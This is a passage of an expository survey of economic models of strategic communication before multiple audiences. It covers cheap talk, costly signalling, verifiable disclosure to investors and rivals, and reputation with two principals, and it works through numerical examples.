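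Under their condition, a sender can report truthfully only if the distance between his bias and the audience's average bias is at most half the average distance that a false report would move the receivers' actions. Both averages weight each receiver in proportion to 1/(k + 3). Suppose an unbiased sender faces two receivers with biases of 0.4 and −0.1, and neither hears from anyone else. The receivers have equal weights, so their average bias is 0.15. A lie would move each action by 1/4, and half of that is 0.125. Since 0.15 is greater than 0.125, the sender cannot be truthful.

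If the first receiver also hears from four honest colleagues who share her bias, a lie would move her action by only 1/8, so her share of the weight falls to one-third and the average bias falls to about 0.07. That is less than half the average movement, which is now about 0.10, so the sender can tell both receivers the truth. If the moderate receiver had the four extra sources instead, the average bias would rise and the sender would be even less credible.

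Hagenbach and Koessler (2008), in *Strategic communication networks*, find that averages play a similar role among players who also want their actions to match. A sender can reveal what he knows through private messages only if his bias is close to the average bias of every subset of the players he informs. If he sends one message to the whole group, his bias has to be close only to the group's average.

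### When the audience chooses whom to hear

So far the audience has been fixed, but in *Strategic Listening* (Fischer, Heinle and Smith, 2016) receivers choose whom to listen to. Two senders know the state, and each of a very large number of receivers can listen to only one of them. How much a sender can reveal depends on the difference between his bias and the average bias of his listeners. If the two are equal (a "balanced audience"), he can reveal everything.

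Suppose the senders' biases are 0.1 and −0.1, and four equally large groups of receivers have biases of 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. If everyone listened to the first sender, his audience's average bias would be 0.1 below his own, and he could say only whether the state is below or above 0.3. But if the groups at 0.4 and −0.2 listen to him and the other two listen to the second sender, the audiences' average biases are 0.1 and −0.1, the same as their senders'. Both senders can then report the exact state, and no receiver has a reason to switch.

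Fischer and colleagues find that full communication is possible if one sender's bias equals the average among all receivers, or if the senders' biases lie on opposite sides of that average and are not too far apart. When receivers disagree more, full communication is possible for more pairs of senders, because two balanced audiences are easier to assemble from a varied population.

The result is fragile if receivers also enjoy listening to someone who shares their views. They then tend to choose like-minded senders, and full communication remains possible only in exceptional cases. The published version, *Constrained listening, audience alignment, and expert communication* (2020), keeps the central finding that a second sender can make communication more informative.

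### Does the sender prefer to speak in public?

If a receiver with bias b learns which of N intervals contains the state, her expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

When the message is public, b̄ replaces b in this formula for both receivers. The sender's expected loss is the sum of the two receivers' losses plus b₁² + b₂². Since b₁² + b₂² is the same in both channels, he prefers the one with the smaller combined loss for the receivers.

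Let the first region have no bias and the second a bias between 1/4 and 1/2. In private, the civil servant tells the first region everything and the second nothing, and his expected payoff is

−1/12 − b₂².

In public, the average bias is b₂/2, which is between 1/8 and 1/4. He can make two statements, divided at 1/2 + b₂, and his expected payoff is

−1/24 − (3/2)b₂².

Public talk is better for him if b₂² is less than 1/12, or a bias below about 0.289. Goltsman and Pavlov's working paper contains both formulas and the same limit, but it mistakenly says private talk is better when the bias is "small enough", when it is better for biases above the limit.

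At a bias of 0.25, the public statement divides the range at 0.75. Each region's expected loss is about 0.036, and their total loss is 0.073, compared with 0.083 when he speaks privately. At a bias of 0.4, the dividing line is 0.9, so the regions usually hear only that the risk is below 0.9. Their total loss is 0.122, and he would rather inform one region fully. At both biases the regions prefer different channels, because the first learns more in private and the second learns more in public.

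The limit of 0.289 depends on the first region's bias. If that bias is −0.1, the two regions' biases partly offset each other, and public talk is better until the second region's bias reaches about 0.48. If the first region's bias is 0.1, the limit is about 0.28.

### Why the ranking alternates

Once the second region's bias falls below 1/4, the civil servant can inform it in private too. As the bias falls further, the better channel changes several times. The table follows from the loss formula, with the first region's bias still at zero.

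| Second region's bias | Intervals it can learn in private | Intervals in public | Better for the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.289 to 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Private |
| 0.25 to 0.289 | 1 | 2 | Public |
| 0.204 to 0.25 | 2 | 2 | Public |
| 0.167 to 0.204 | 2 | 2 | Private |
| 0.083 to 0.167 | 2 | 3 | Private |
| 0.05 to 0.083 | 3 | 4 | Private |
| 0.044 to 0.05 | 3 | 5 | Private |
| 0.042 to 0.044 | 3 | 5 | Public |
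| 0.038 to 0.042 | 4 | 5 | Public |

This is because a receiver's expected loss is exactly one-third of her bias at each bias where one more interval is about to become possible (1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on), and slightly less than a third between those points. In private, only the second region has a loss, of about b₂/3. In public, each region has a loss of about a third of b₂/2, so the total is again about b₂/3.

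The two channels are therefore nearly equal, and the better one for a given b₂ is whichever falls further below b₂/3. Private talk gives exactly b₂/3 when b₂ is 1/4, 1/12 or 1/24. Public talk does so when b₂ is 1/6, 1/12 or 1/20, because the average bias is half of b₂. The sender is therefore indifferent between the channels at 1/12.

These later reversals matter little, because for biases between 0.038 and 1/12 the receivers' combined loss in one channel is always within 5% of their combined loss in the other. The choice of channel matters more when the second region's bias is well above 1/4, or when the biases are large and opposite.

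Public talk is more reliably better than private talk when both receivers are moderately biased. Goltsman and Pavlov show that it is better whenever both biases are between 1/12 and 1/4 in absolute value, unless the biases are identical, which makes the two channels equivalent. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the receivers' combined loss is 0.087 in public and 0.092 in private. In this range a receiver's loss rises with the square of her bias, so two receivers with the average bias lose less in total than one above it and one below it. The same argument applies to each lower range where both biases allow the same number of intervals in private, such as 1/24 to 1/12.

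All these comparisons assume a sender who wants each action to match the state. They can change when he only wants the receivers to agree. In *Going Public* (2026), a principal needs a group to accept a project and would always send each member the private message most likely to win that member over. Members therefore learn from private messages only that the principal has proposed the project. The principal can achieve any outcome with public messages that he can achieve with private ones, so public communication is never worse.

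## Signals that are costly to send

A sender whose words are not credible may still prove the truth by doing something expensive. In Spence's example, a high-type worker gets enough education that a low-type worker would not find it worth copying. The amount needed depends on what the low type would gain by passing for the high type. A second audience that sees the same education changes that gain.

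### The truth-telling conditions with a second audience

As before, an employer pays 1 more to a worker she believes is the high type. An amount e of education costs the low type e and the high type e/2. Now suppose a professional association also sees the worker's education and gives its hardest unpaid work to members it believes are the high type. This work takes time worth 0.4 to the worker.

Let R_L be what the low type gains from both audiences together if they believe he is the high type rather than the low type, and let R_H be the same gain for the high type. Let d be the amount of education the high type takes beyond what the low type takes. A separating equilibrium has to meet two truth-telling conditions:

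- The low type does not copy the high type, which requires R_L ≤ d.
- The high type does not copy the low type, which requires R_H ≥ d/2.

The extra education d must therefore lie between R_L and 2R_H. If R_L is greater than 2R_H, no amount of education separates the types.

| Penalty for low type | Penalty for high type | R_L | R_H | Extra education that separates the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
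| None | None | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | No amount works |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | None needed |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | No amount works |
| 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Low type takes 0.4 to 0.6 more |

With a penalty of 0.4, the high type can prove himself with 0.6 units of education instead of 1, because the low type has less to gain from copying him. The high type is still worse off than he would be without the association. He earns 2, loses 0.4 to the association and spends 0.3 on education, which leaves him 1.3 instead of 1.5.

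With a penalty of 1.2, both types would rather be taken for the low type, so the high type will not spend anything on education to prove that he is high. The low type cannot use education to prove that he is low. He would spend at most 0.2 on it, and the high type would copy any amount below 0.4, since education costs the high type half as much.

The penalty may also differ between the types. Suppose the association's work takes the low type three times as long as the high type, so that the penalty is 1.2 for the low type and 0.4 for the high type. The low type now prefers to tell the truth, as does the high type, so a simple statement is credible and neither has to buy education. In the two-state test, the high type's gains from telling the truth are 1 with the employer and −0.4 with the association, and the low type's are −1 and 1.2. The sums are 0.6 and 0.2, so this is mutual discipline.

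If the penalties are reversed, perhaps because the high type's time is more valuable, each type wants to be taken for the other and separation is impossible. In the last row of the table, both types want to be taken for the low type, but the low type wants it three times as much. He can therefore prove that he is low by taking more education than the high type, even though education costs him twice as much.

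An audience may also impose a penalty only when it is fairly sure of a worker's type. Suppose the association imposes its 1.2 penalty on both types, but only on members it thinks are more than 75% likely to be the high type. If half of all workers are high types and nobody reveals anything, each earns 0.5 more than a known low type and escapes the penalty. A worker does best with a reputation that is good but does not exceed the 75% threshold. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *What is a good reputation?*, make the general point that when audiences differ, a better reputation need not bring a higher return.

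### What share of the reward goes on proof

In the table's second row, the high type spends 0.3 to get a reward of 0.6. Without the association, he spends 0.5 to get a reward of 1. He loses half of the reward in both cases.

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, show that this is a general pattern when types vary continuously and a signal's cost is the product of two parts, one depending on the signal and the other on the type. The share of the reward that a type spends on separating himself does not change if all rewards double, or if the signal becomes harder to send. If the reward is proportional to θ^β and the cost of any given signal is proportional to θ^−σ, every type loses the same share:

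β/(β + σ).

The share is larger if rewards rise steeply with the type an observer perceives (a high β), and smaller if higher types have a large cost advantage (a high σ).

Their model has one observer, but the reward can include anything a second audience adds or takes away. The outcome then depends on how the second audience's penalty varies with the sender's perceived type. Suppose types lie between 0 and 1, an employer pays θ to a sender it believes is type θ, and a signal of size a costs a sender of type θ an amount a/θ. Senders then spend half the reward on signalling. If a second audience imposes a penalty of 0.4θ, the reward falls to 0.6θ, and senders still spend half of it on signalling.

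If the penalty is instead 0.4θ², the highest type again has a reward of 0.6, but by Frankel and Kartik's general formula he spends only 39% of it on signalling. This penalty grows fastest near the top, so imitators gain less by passing for a slightly higher type, and less education is enough to deter them.

### Signals that no one is expected to send

With cheap talk, receivers can respond to an unexpected message as if they had heard a familiar one. This does not work with costly signals, because a sender who skips an expensive signal saves money whatever the receivers believe. In *A belief-based approach to signaling*, Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025) study games in which a sender chooses both a costly signal and a free message. They show that in equilibrium, for each unused signal, the receiver must have a single response that is optimal under some belief and makes the signal unattractive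 to every type of sender.

The two-type example shows how a second audience affects this requirement. Suppose that half of all workers are high types, and that wages and penalties are proportional to the probability the audiences assign to the high type. If the penalty is 0.4 for both types, there is an equilibrium in which everyone takes 0.2 units of education, so education reveals nothing about a worker's type. Each worker gains 0.3 from being thought average. Both types take the education because anyone who skips it is taken for a low type and gains nothing.

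If the penalty is 1.2 for the low type and 0.4 for the high type, the two types cannot both keep taking education that reveals nothing, because one of them would always gain by skipping it. Suppose everyone took some education and one worker skipped it. If the audiences then thought him less likely to be the high type, or did not change their minds, a low type would gain by skipping. If they thought him more likely to be the high type, a high type would gain.

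### When a report is more than talk

In the accounting choice that Farrell and Gibbons discuss, the firm's tax bill depends on the report itself, so the report is not cheap talk. Suppose a firm has two identical units in stock, an older one that cost 6 to make and a newer one that cost 10. The firm sells one unit for 15. Under "first in, first out" (FIFO), it deducts the older cost and reports a profit of 9. Under "last in, first out" (LIFO), it deducts the newer cost and reports 5. If the tax rate is 40%, FIFO costs the firm an extra 1.6 in tax, which it would owe even if the tax authority already knew everything about the firm.

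The extra tax can make the choice informative. Bar-Yosef, Hughes and Venezia argue in *The LIFO/FIFO Choice as a Signal of Future Costs* that firms with lower production costs gain less from LIFO's tax advantage, so they can use FIFO to show investors that they are efficient. Suppose an efficient firm made its newer unit for 7. It would report a profit of 8 under LIFO, so FIFO would cost it only 0.4 in extra tax. If investors value a firm at 1 more when they believe it is efficient, the efficient firm chooses FIFO and the inefficient firm chooses LIFO. If they valued it at 2 more, both firms would choose FIFO and investors would learn nothing from the choice.

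Jung (1989), in *Strategic choice of inventory accounting methods*, gives another explanation, in which the audience that matters is the firm's competitors. Some firms keep FIFO and give up a large tax saving because the accounting method conveys private information to those competitors. Jung's model also offers a reason for the fall in share prices that most empirical studies had found when firms adopted LIFO. Both explanations account for firms that pay more tax than they need to, so the existence of such firms does not by itself show which audience they had in mind.

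### Raising money in front of a rival

In the research race that Bhattacharya and Ritter studied, whatever a firm discloses to impress investors also helps its rivals.

A small example shows why such a disclosure can be believable. After carrying out its project, a strong firm will be worth 4 and a weak one 2. Each must raise 1 by selling shares, and investors demand shares worth what they pay. Either firm could publish findings that would help rivals and reduce its own value by 0.8.

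- If the strong firm publishes and investors recognise it as strong, its value is 3.2. After selling shares worth 1, its owners keep 2.2. If it stays silent and investors take it for the weak firm, it has to sell half its shares, and the owners keep 2.
- If the weak firm stays silent, it sells half its shares and the owners keep 1. If it publishes to pass for the strong firm, it has to sell only 1/3.2 of its shares, but its value falls to 1.2 and the owners keep about 0.83.

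Only the strong firm publishes. Publication reduces both firms' value by the same amount, so the strong firm doesn't have the cost advantage that Spence's high-type worker has. The strong firm gains more from publishing because the shares it avoids selling are worth more.

This result depends on the harm done by rivals. If a firm lost only 0.3 by publishing, the weak firm would publish too, and investors would learn nothing from publication. If the loss were 1.2, the strong firm would prefer to stay silent. Separation is possible if the loss is between about 0.59 and 1. In an early abstract, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980) report that a signalling equilibrium exists for a broad range of parameter values in a standard model of innovation.

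Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein reach a different conclusion about a firm whose financing contract is visible to a rival. In their model, as described in Wanzenried's *Signaling with Capital Structure Revisited* (2002), the firm issues debt and then competes with a rival that does not know the level of demand. The rival learns what it can from the contract and adjusts its behaviour, which changes the firm's profit.

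Gertner and colleagues' main result is that the equilibria they consider reasonable are those that maximise expected gross profit (profit before the firm pays its investors), calculated before anyone knows the firm's type. Often all of these equilibria are pooling, whereas earlier work on capital markets had concentrated on separating ones.

This example shows why the average over types matters. Demand is equally likely to be high or low, and the firm needs to raise 5. A rival expands if it knows demand is high and cuts back if it knows demand is low.

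| Demand | Gross profit if the rival learns demand | Gross profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 13 |
| Low | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 8.5 |

If the two types sign different contracts, investors know which type they are dealing with and require 5 from each. The high-demand firm keeps 5 and the low-demand firm keeps 1. If both types instead sign a contract that pays investors 7.4 when gross profit is 13 and 2.6 when it is 4, investors still receive 5 on average, but the firm keeps 5.6 if demand is high and 1.4 if it is low. Both types prefer the shared contract, so they seem to have no reason to keep revealing their types.

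Investors who break even receive the same amount on average whether the types share a contract or have separate ones, so the types can gain as a group only from the rival's response. If not knowing demand made the rival less cautious, so that the high-demand firm earned 11 instead of 13, average gross profit under a shared contract would be 7.5. No shared contract could then make both types better off than separate ones.

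Operations researchers are still interested in the same two audiences. *Strategic Financing and Information Revelation Amid Market Competition*, a recent article in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, draws on Gertner and colleagues as well as Farrell and Gibbons.

### Investors and a regulator

A regulated firm such as an electricity supplier faces a similar conflict. It wants investors to think it is valuable, but it wants its regulator to think its costs are high, so that it will be allowed to charge more. Spiegel and Spulber (1997), in *Capital Structure with Countervailing Incentives*, study how such a firm chooses between debt and equity when both audiences can see the choice.

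If the firm needs to make a large investment, high-cost and low-cost firms choose the same capital structure in equilibrium, so neither audience can learn anything about costs from that choice. If the investment is small or medium-sized, the two types can choose different structures, with high-cost firms issuing more equity.

The two outcomes resemble rows of the table for the worker and the association. Good news for investors brings a penalty from the regulator, but whether the types separate depends on how the total reward compares across types, not on this conflict alone.

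Wanzenried notes that most studies up to 2002 had found no systematic relationship between a firm's announced change in debt and its market value, although standard signalling models predict one. Pooling might help to explain this, since no relationship should appear if firms pool because a second audience is watching. But Wanzenried's own model explains it without a second audience, using managers whose effort affects profits. The missing relationship is therefore weak evidence for either account.

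### Employers and peers

Austen-Smith and Fryer (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of "Acting White"*, study a student whose two audiences want to know different things, whereas both audiences in the examples so far want to know the same fact. According to some ethnographers, when Black students in the United States work hard at school, their peers accuse them of "acting white".

The student knows his ability, which matters to employers, and his "social type", which matters to his peer group. The two are statistically independent. He divides his time between education and leisure, and leisure is worth more to him if the group accepts him, especially if his social type is high. Employers see his education and pay what they expect him to produce. The group also sees his education and decides whether to accept him. It wants members it can depend on in difficult times, meaning those with a high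 social type. It has no preference about their education or wealth.

If the group already knows each student's social type, students of different ability choose different amounts of education, so employers can tell them apart. If employers already know each student's ability, there is an equilibrium in which education reveals a student's social type to the group. If both are private, education cannot fully separate students by ability and social type.

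In the simplest version of the resulting equilibrium, a group accepts only people with no education. Suppose acceptance is worth 0.5 to a student with a high social type and 0.1 to one with a low social type. Education would leave a student better off by between 0.2 and 1, depending on his ability, if he gave up the group.

- Every student with a low social type gets an education, because it is worth at least 0.2 to him and the group is worth only 0.1.
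- Students with a high social type give up education if it is worth less than 0.5 to them. Abler ones get an education and lose the group.

The group therefore has reason to accept students without an education and reject those with one. Everyone without an education has a high social type. Those with one are, at best, a cross-section of the population, and the model assumes that the group would not accept someone chosen at random. The rule excludes some able students who would have been good members. Members treat education as a sign that a student may not value the group, although none of them dislikes education itself.

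Austen-Smith and Fryer find that students with a high social type fall into at most three ranges of ability. In the lowest range, if it exists, students of different ability choose different low levels of education. In the middle range, they all choose the same low level. The group accepts students in both of these ranges. The most able students study as much as students of equal ability with a low social type, and the group rejects them.

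In this model, better job prospects lead more students to leave the group and get an education, but those who remain may study even less. If membership becomes more valuable, more able students give up their education to stay in the group.

The evidence on whether peers penalise achievement is disputed. As Austen-Smith and Fryer report, Cook and Ludwig (1998) found that Black students with high grades were no less popular than Black students with low grades. Fryer and Torelli (2004) instead compared how popularity varied with grades among Black and white students, and found a large difference. The difference was greatest in schools where fewer than 20% of students were Black, and absent in private schools. Austen-Smith and Fryer argue that this fits their model, since education is a stronger signal of loyalty where students have a real chance to leave the group. They acknowledge that most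 of the model's predictions are consistent with other theories of how people sort themselves into groups.

### A reputation with two audiences

A sender who deals with the same audiences repeatedly can build a reputation through a series of costly actions. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) shows that the value of this reputation depends on whether the audiences see the same actions.

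One of Bar-Isaac and Deb's examples is a manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director. In the working-paper version (2013), the manager takes two actions in each period, which we can think of as two projects. He can run each project in the finance style, the marketing style or a compromise between them. Only he knows which of the two styles suits him. That style costs him nothing, a compromise costs him c, and the opposite style costs him C. Each director values a project at 1 if it is in her own style, m if it is a compromise and 0 if it is in the other style. She rewards the manager according to the value she expects from both projects.

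Suppose m = 0.8, c = 0.3 and C = 0.5, and the manager values a payoff next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. If he had no reputation to consider, he would run both projects in his own style and receive a payoff of 2.

If both directors see both projects, he can do better by compromising on each. The directors' rewards total 3.2 and his costs are 0.6, so he receives 2.6 in every period. He could save 0.6 today by using his own style, but both directors would then know his type and expect that style from him in future. His payoff would fall to 2 in every later period. If δ is the weight he puts on next period's payoff, compromise is an equilibrium whenever

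c ≤ δ(2m − 1).

The directors must therefore value a compromise at more than half as much as their favourite style, however patient the manager is.

Now suppose each director sees only one of the projects. Compromise is no longer an equilibrium, because a manager suited to finance would switch to the finance style on the project that the finance director sees. This costs him nothing and convinces her that he is her type, while the marketing director does not notice. In equilibrium, both types of manager give each director her favourite style on the project she can see. Each director realises that the other project is done in the other director's favourite style, so she pays only 1. The manager receives 2 in total but spends 0.5 on the style he is not suited to, which leaves him 1.5.

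The manager would be better off if everyone expected him to use his own style, but with these numbers that is not an equilibrium. A manager suited to finance could run one marketing project at a cost of C = 0.5, and the marketing director would then pay him 2 in every later period. C would have to be at least 2δ/(1 − δ), which is 18 here, to deter him. A manager who found the other style harder could therefore be better off, because nobody would expect him to pretend.

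These results cover equilibria in which the manager does not randomise and his actions depend only on what the directors currently believe. Such equilibria do not always exist, and in this example there are none with separate observation if C is between 0.9 and 18. However, Bar-Isaac and Deb show that compromise cannot continue indefinitely when the directors see different projects, even if the manager can randomise.

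With cheap talk, a sender can always resort to an equilibrium in which the receivers ignore him. The manager can't do this when each director watches a different project, because each will draw conclusions from what he does on the project she watches. Bar-Isaac and Deb suggest that if he cannot arrange for the directors to see the same work, he may do better to give up the rewards from one and commit to serving the other.

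## Facts that can be proved or withheld

A sender with verifiable evidence can convince receivers without an expensive signal. Whether he shows it depends on how they would interpret silence.

### Why a single audience learns everything

Suppose a firm for sale is equally likely to be worth 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The owner knows its value and can prove it for free. If no owner offered proof, a buyer would pay the average, 6. Owners of firms worth 8 or 10 would do better to prove their value. The remaining firms are worth 4 on average, so the owner of a firm worth 6 offers proof too. The average then falls to 3, and the owner of a firm worth 4 does the same. In the end, a buyer who sees no proof pays only 2.

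Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that it leads to full disclosure if evidence is free and the buyer knows that the seller has it. Marra's *The Influence of Proprietary Disclosure Costs on the Decision to Go Public* (2001) compares it with Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which sellers cannot prove quality and the owners of better cars withdraw. When sellers can prove quality, those with better goods disclose it instead of leaving the market.

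Unravelling can stop early even with one audience. In Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), proof has a fixed cost, such as an auditor's fee. If the firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and proof costs 0.1, owners disclose only values above 0.2. At that cutoff, an owner who discloses keeps 0.1 after paying for proof, which equals the average value of the firms that stay silent.

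Dye (1985) instead assumes that some sellers have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. If a seller has evidence half the time, he shows it only when the value is above about 0.41. Buyers pay 0.41 when they see no proof, because a silent seller may have no evidence.

### A rival in the audience

A second audience can also stop unravelling if its response to good news hurts the sender. Suppose demand for a firm's product is equally likely to be high or low. A firm can prove that demand is high by showing its orders, but it cannot prove that it has no orders. Investors pay 10 for a firm they know has high demand, 0 for one they know has low demand, and 5 if no firm discloses anything. A rival enters the market only if it knows that demand is high, and its entry costs the firm D.

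In a disclosure equilibrium, a firm with high demand shows its orders and gets 10 − D. If it stayed silent, everyone would assume its demand was low and it would get 0, so it discloses if D is at most 10.

In a silent equilibrium, the firm gets 5 whatever its demand, and the rival stays out. A firm with high demand could get 10 − D by showing its orders, so it stays silent only if D is at least 5.

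| Cost of entry | Is disclosure an equilibrium? | Is silence an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Yes | No |
| Between 5 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10 | No | Yes |

If D is 8, a firm with high demand gets 2 by disclosing. By staying silent it would get 0 if investors expect it to disclose and 5 if they expect silence, so disclosure and silence are both equilibria. There is also an equilibrium in which it discloses three-quarters of the time. Investors then pay 2 for a silent firm, so a firm with high demand is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent.

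The last row of the table changes if a firm can also prove low demand. Suppose D is 12 and everyone would take silence to mean high demand. A firm with low demand would then prove it to keep the rival out. A firm with high demand would gain nothing by staying silent, so full disclosure is again an equilibrium, as is silence. When only investors are listening, a silent firm is hurt most if they infer that its news is bad, but a dangerous rival can make it more harmful to be thought to have good news.

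### Hiding good news along with bad

*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) studies a firm that must sell shares to pay for an investment and acts in the interest of its initial shareholders. Its disclosures are verifiable. If a rival enters the market, the two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and the firm's cost of disclosure is the profit it loses.

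They conclude that a stronger threat of entry encourages disclosure. The two-state example suggests why. Suppose D is 8, but the rival now enters unless it knows that demand is low. Silence no longer keeps the rival out. A firm with high demand would get 5 − 8 = −3 in the silent equilibrium and 2 by showing its orders, so only the equilibrium with disclosure remains. Clinch and Verrecchia (1997) conclude, by contrast, that more competition reduces disclosure among firms that are already competing.

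Wagenhofer's *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (1990) allows for many degrees of good and bad news, all of which the firm can prove. A rival acts against the firm if it believes the firm's value is at least K, and this costs the firm C. The firm wants the highest possible share price, net of this cost. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates the main results:

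- Full disclosure is always an equilibrium.
- Complete silence never is.
- In some cases there are also partial equilibria, in which the firm withholds bad news and some or all of the news good enough to provoke the rival.

If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, K is 0.8 and C is 0.6, there are three equilibria:

| Values the firm withholds | Price when it is silent | Firm's average payoff |
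|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.38 |
| Below 0.26, and from 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Below 0.43, and above 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

In the last of these, a firm worth 0.9 gets 0.43 by staying silent, but would get only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 by proving its value. A firm worth 0.7 discloses its value, because doing so does not provoke the rival. Firms with bad news also have to stay silent, because otherwise the rival would know that every silent firm was worth attacking.

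The firms cannot all stay silent in equilibrium, because some have moderately good news to disclose. If all were silent, the price would be 0.5, and a firm worth 0.79 could prove its value without provoking the rival. If K were below 0.5, the rival would act against silent firms anyway, so the best firms would have nothing to lose by disclosing. The two-state example had a silent equilibrium because its only good news would have provoked the rival.

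Partial disclosure requires some balance between the firm's concern about investors and its concern about the rival. With K at 0.4, C must be between about 0.28 and 0.4. Below that range the firm cares mainly about investors, and above it mainly about the rival, so in either case it discloses everything, as it would with one audience. With K at 0.8, partial disclosure is possible at any C above about 0.57. Marra takes the model to predict full disclosure in the most competitive industries, where rivals are easily provoked and do a lot of harm.

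When both kinds of equilibrium exist, Wagenhofer expects the partial kind, because the firm prefers it and a learning process can lead to it. The average payoffs in the table support the first reason. Investors pay 0.5 on average in every equilibrium, so the firm's average payoff depends only on how often the rival acts.

Feltham and Xie (1992), in *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types*, extend Darrough and Stoughton's model to many degrees of news and let the rival have private knowledge of its own cost of entry. According to Marra, they find that a full-disclosure equilibrium cannot exist if the harm from entry varies with the firm's news and the firm needs little capital, but that a partial-disclosure equilibrium always exists in that case.

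The two-state example shows that full disclosure can be ruled out when the harm from entry varies with demand. Suppose firms can prove either level of demand, and entry costs a firm 12 if demand is high and 6 if it is low. A firm with high demand gets −2 by disclosing, and would get 0 by staying silent if the audience took silence to mean low demand. A firm with low demand gets 0 by disclosing, and would get 10 − 6 = 4 by staying silent if the audience took silence to mean high demand. If silence left the audience unsure, both firms would prefer it to disclosure, so no interpretation of silence makes both willing to disclose.

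Suijs adds a fixed cost of proof to Wagenhofer's model. Full disclosure is then never an equilibrium, however small the cost, and complete silence can be one. With a cost of 0.1, complete silence is possible if K is above 0.5 and at most 0.6, and C is at least 0.4. Under these conditions, a firm always gains less from proving moderately good news than the proof costs.

A firm may pay to prove bad news. If K is 0.3, C is 0.6 and proof costs 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which only firms worth between 0.3 and 0.5 stay silent. The rival attacks them, and firms worth less than 0.3 pay 0.1 to show that they are not worth attacking.

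### Statements that nobody can check

An earnings forecast is harder to verify than an order book. *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users* (Newman and Sansing, 1993) studies a firm that knows its future dividend but cannot prove what it says about it. The firm acts for its existing shareholders, who want accurate information so that they can spread their spending over two periods. It would tell them the truth in private, but a public statement also reaches a potential rival, whose entry would cost the firm a fixed amount.

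The rival's presence can make the firm's statements uninformative, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Newman and Sansing also find equilibria in which the firm reveals only a range, and another in which better firms give exact figures while worse firms stay silent.

An example shows how exact figures can be credible without proof. Suppose the dividend is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and shareholders lose the square of the error in their expectation. The rival enters if it expects a dividend of at least 0.5, and entry costs the firm 0.09. In one equilibrium, firms with dividends above 0.6 state the exact figure and all others stay silent.

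After silence, shareholders expect 0.3 and the rival stays out. A firm at 0.8 could avoid entry by staying silent, but its shareholders would lose 0.25 from the error. It could also name a slightly lower figure, but the rival would still enter. A firm at 0.6 is indifferent because its shareholders' loss from silence, 0.09, equals the loss from entry. If the loss from entry were 0.16, the cutoff would rise to 0.8.

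*Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Gigler, 1994) removes the one honest relationship in that model. The firm also acts for its current shareholders, but it is selling shares to new investors, so it wants to exaggerate demand to them and understate it to its competitor. It cannot prove anything it says, and neither audience would believe a private statement. Gigler asks whether the firm's fear of its competitor can make its public statements believable to investors.

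The lecture slides *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)* (Raghunandan, 2015) give the equations. The product's price is t, the strength of demand, minus the two firms' combined output. Only the first firm knows t. The competitor produces one-third of what it expects t to be. If the competitor produces q, the first firm's profit is (t − q)²/4. Investors provide a fixed amount of capital in return for a share of profits that they expect to be worth that amount.

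Suppose t is either 12 or 6. If everyone knows the truth, the firm's profit is 16 when t is 12 and 4 when t is 6. If demand is high but the firm says it is low, the competitor produces less and the firm's profit rises to 25. But investors, who expect a profit of only 4, ask for a much larger share of the firm. If demand is low but the firm says it is high, it can sell its shares at a better price, but the competitor produces more and the firm's profit falls to 1. The table shows what current shareholders keep.

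| Capital needed | High demand, truth | High demand, lie | Low demand, truth | Low demand, lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18.75 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 14 | 12.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3.5 | 12.5 | 3.13 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

The firm does better by telling the truth in both states if it needs between about 1.7 and 3.2 from investors. If it needed less, it would understate high demand to hold back its competitor. If it needed more, it would claim that low demand is high to impress investors. Within the range, investors can believe a claim of high demand because a firm with low demand would do worse by making it. Because the firm keeps a share of its profit, its payoff is not the sum of separate payoffs from the two audiences, so the test has to compare whole payoffs.

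When demand can take any value in a range, the firm can credibly reveal only intervals. With a capital need of 2, a firm whose exact reports were believed would exaggerate slightly when t is below about 7.3 and understate slightly when t is above it. The two temptations cancel out only at that level. Gigler finds that intervals can be informative if the firm needs neither too little capital nor too much. In an equilibrium with two intervals, a greater need for capital makes statements about high demand more precise and statements about low demand vaguer.

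Competitors therefore have opposite effects on what investors learn in the two kinds of model. Without a competitor, investors would learn everything in Wagenhofer's model, so a competitor can only reduce what they learn, whereas in Gigler's model they would learn nothing without one.

### Certified claims before two audiences

In *Lobbying with two audiences*, Koessler (2008) compares public and private communication when the sender can certify his claims. He finds that certification rules out mutual discipline but makes mutual subversion possible, which reverses Farrell and Gibbons's results for cheap talk.

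Certification makes it easier for a sender to inform a receiver in private. With cheap talk and two states, the sender's gain from being believed must be non-negative in both states. With certification, it has to be non-negative in only one. If he wants a receiver to know the truth in state 1, he will show her the evidence whenever the state is 1, so she can take silence to mean state 2. For example, a firm with audited accounts can inform its union in private, because it wants to prove that profits are low when they are.

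Private certification therefore fails with a receiver only if the sender prefers to mislead her in both states. If it fails with both receivers, he always gains by misleading either of them, so speaking in public cannot help and mutual discipline is impossible.

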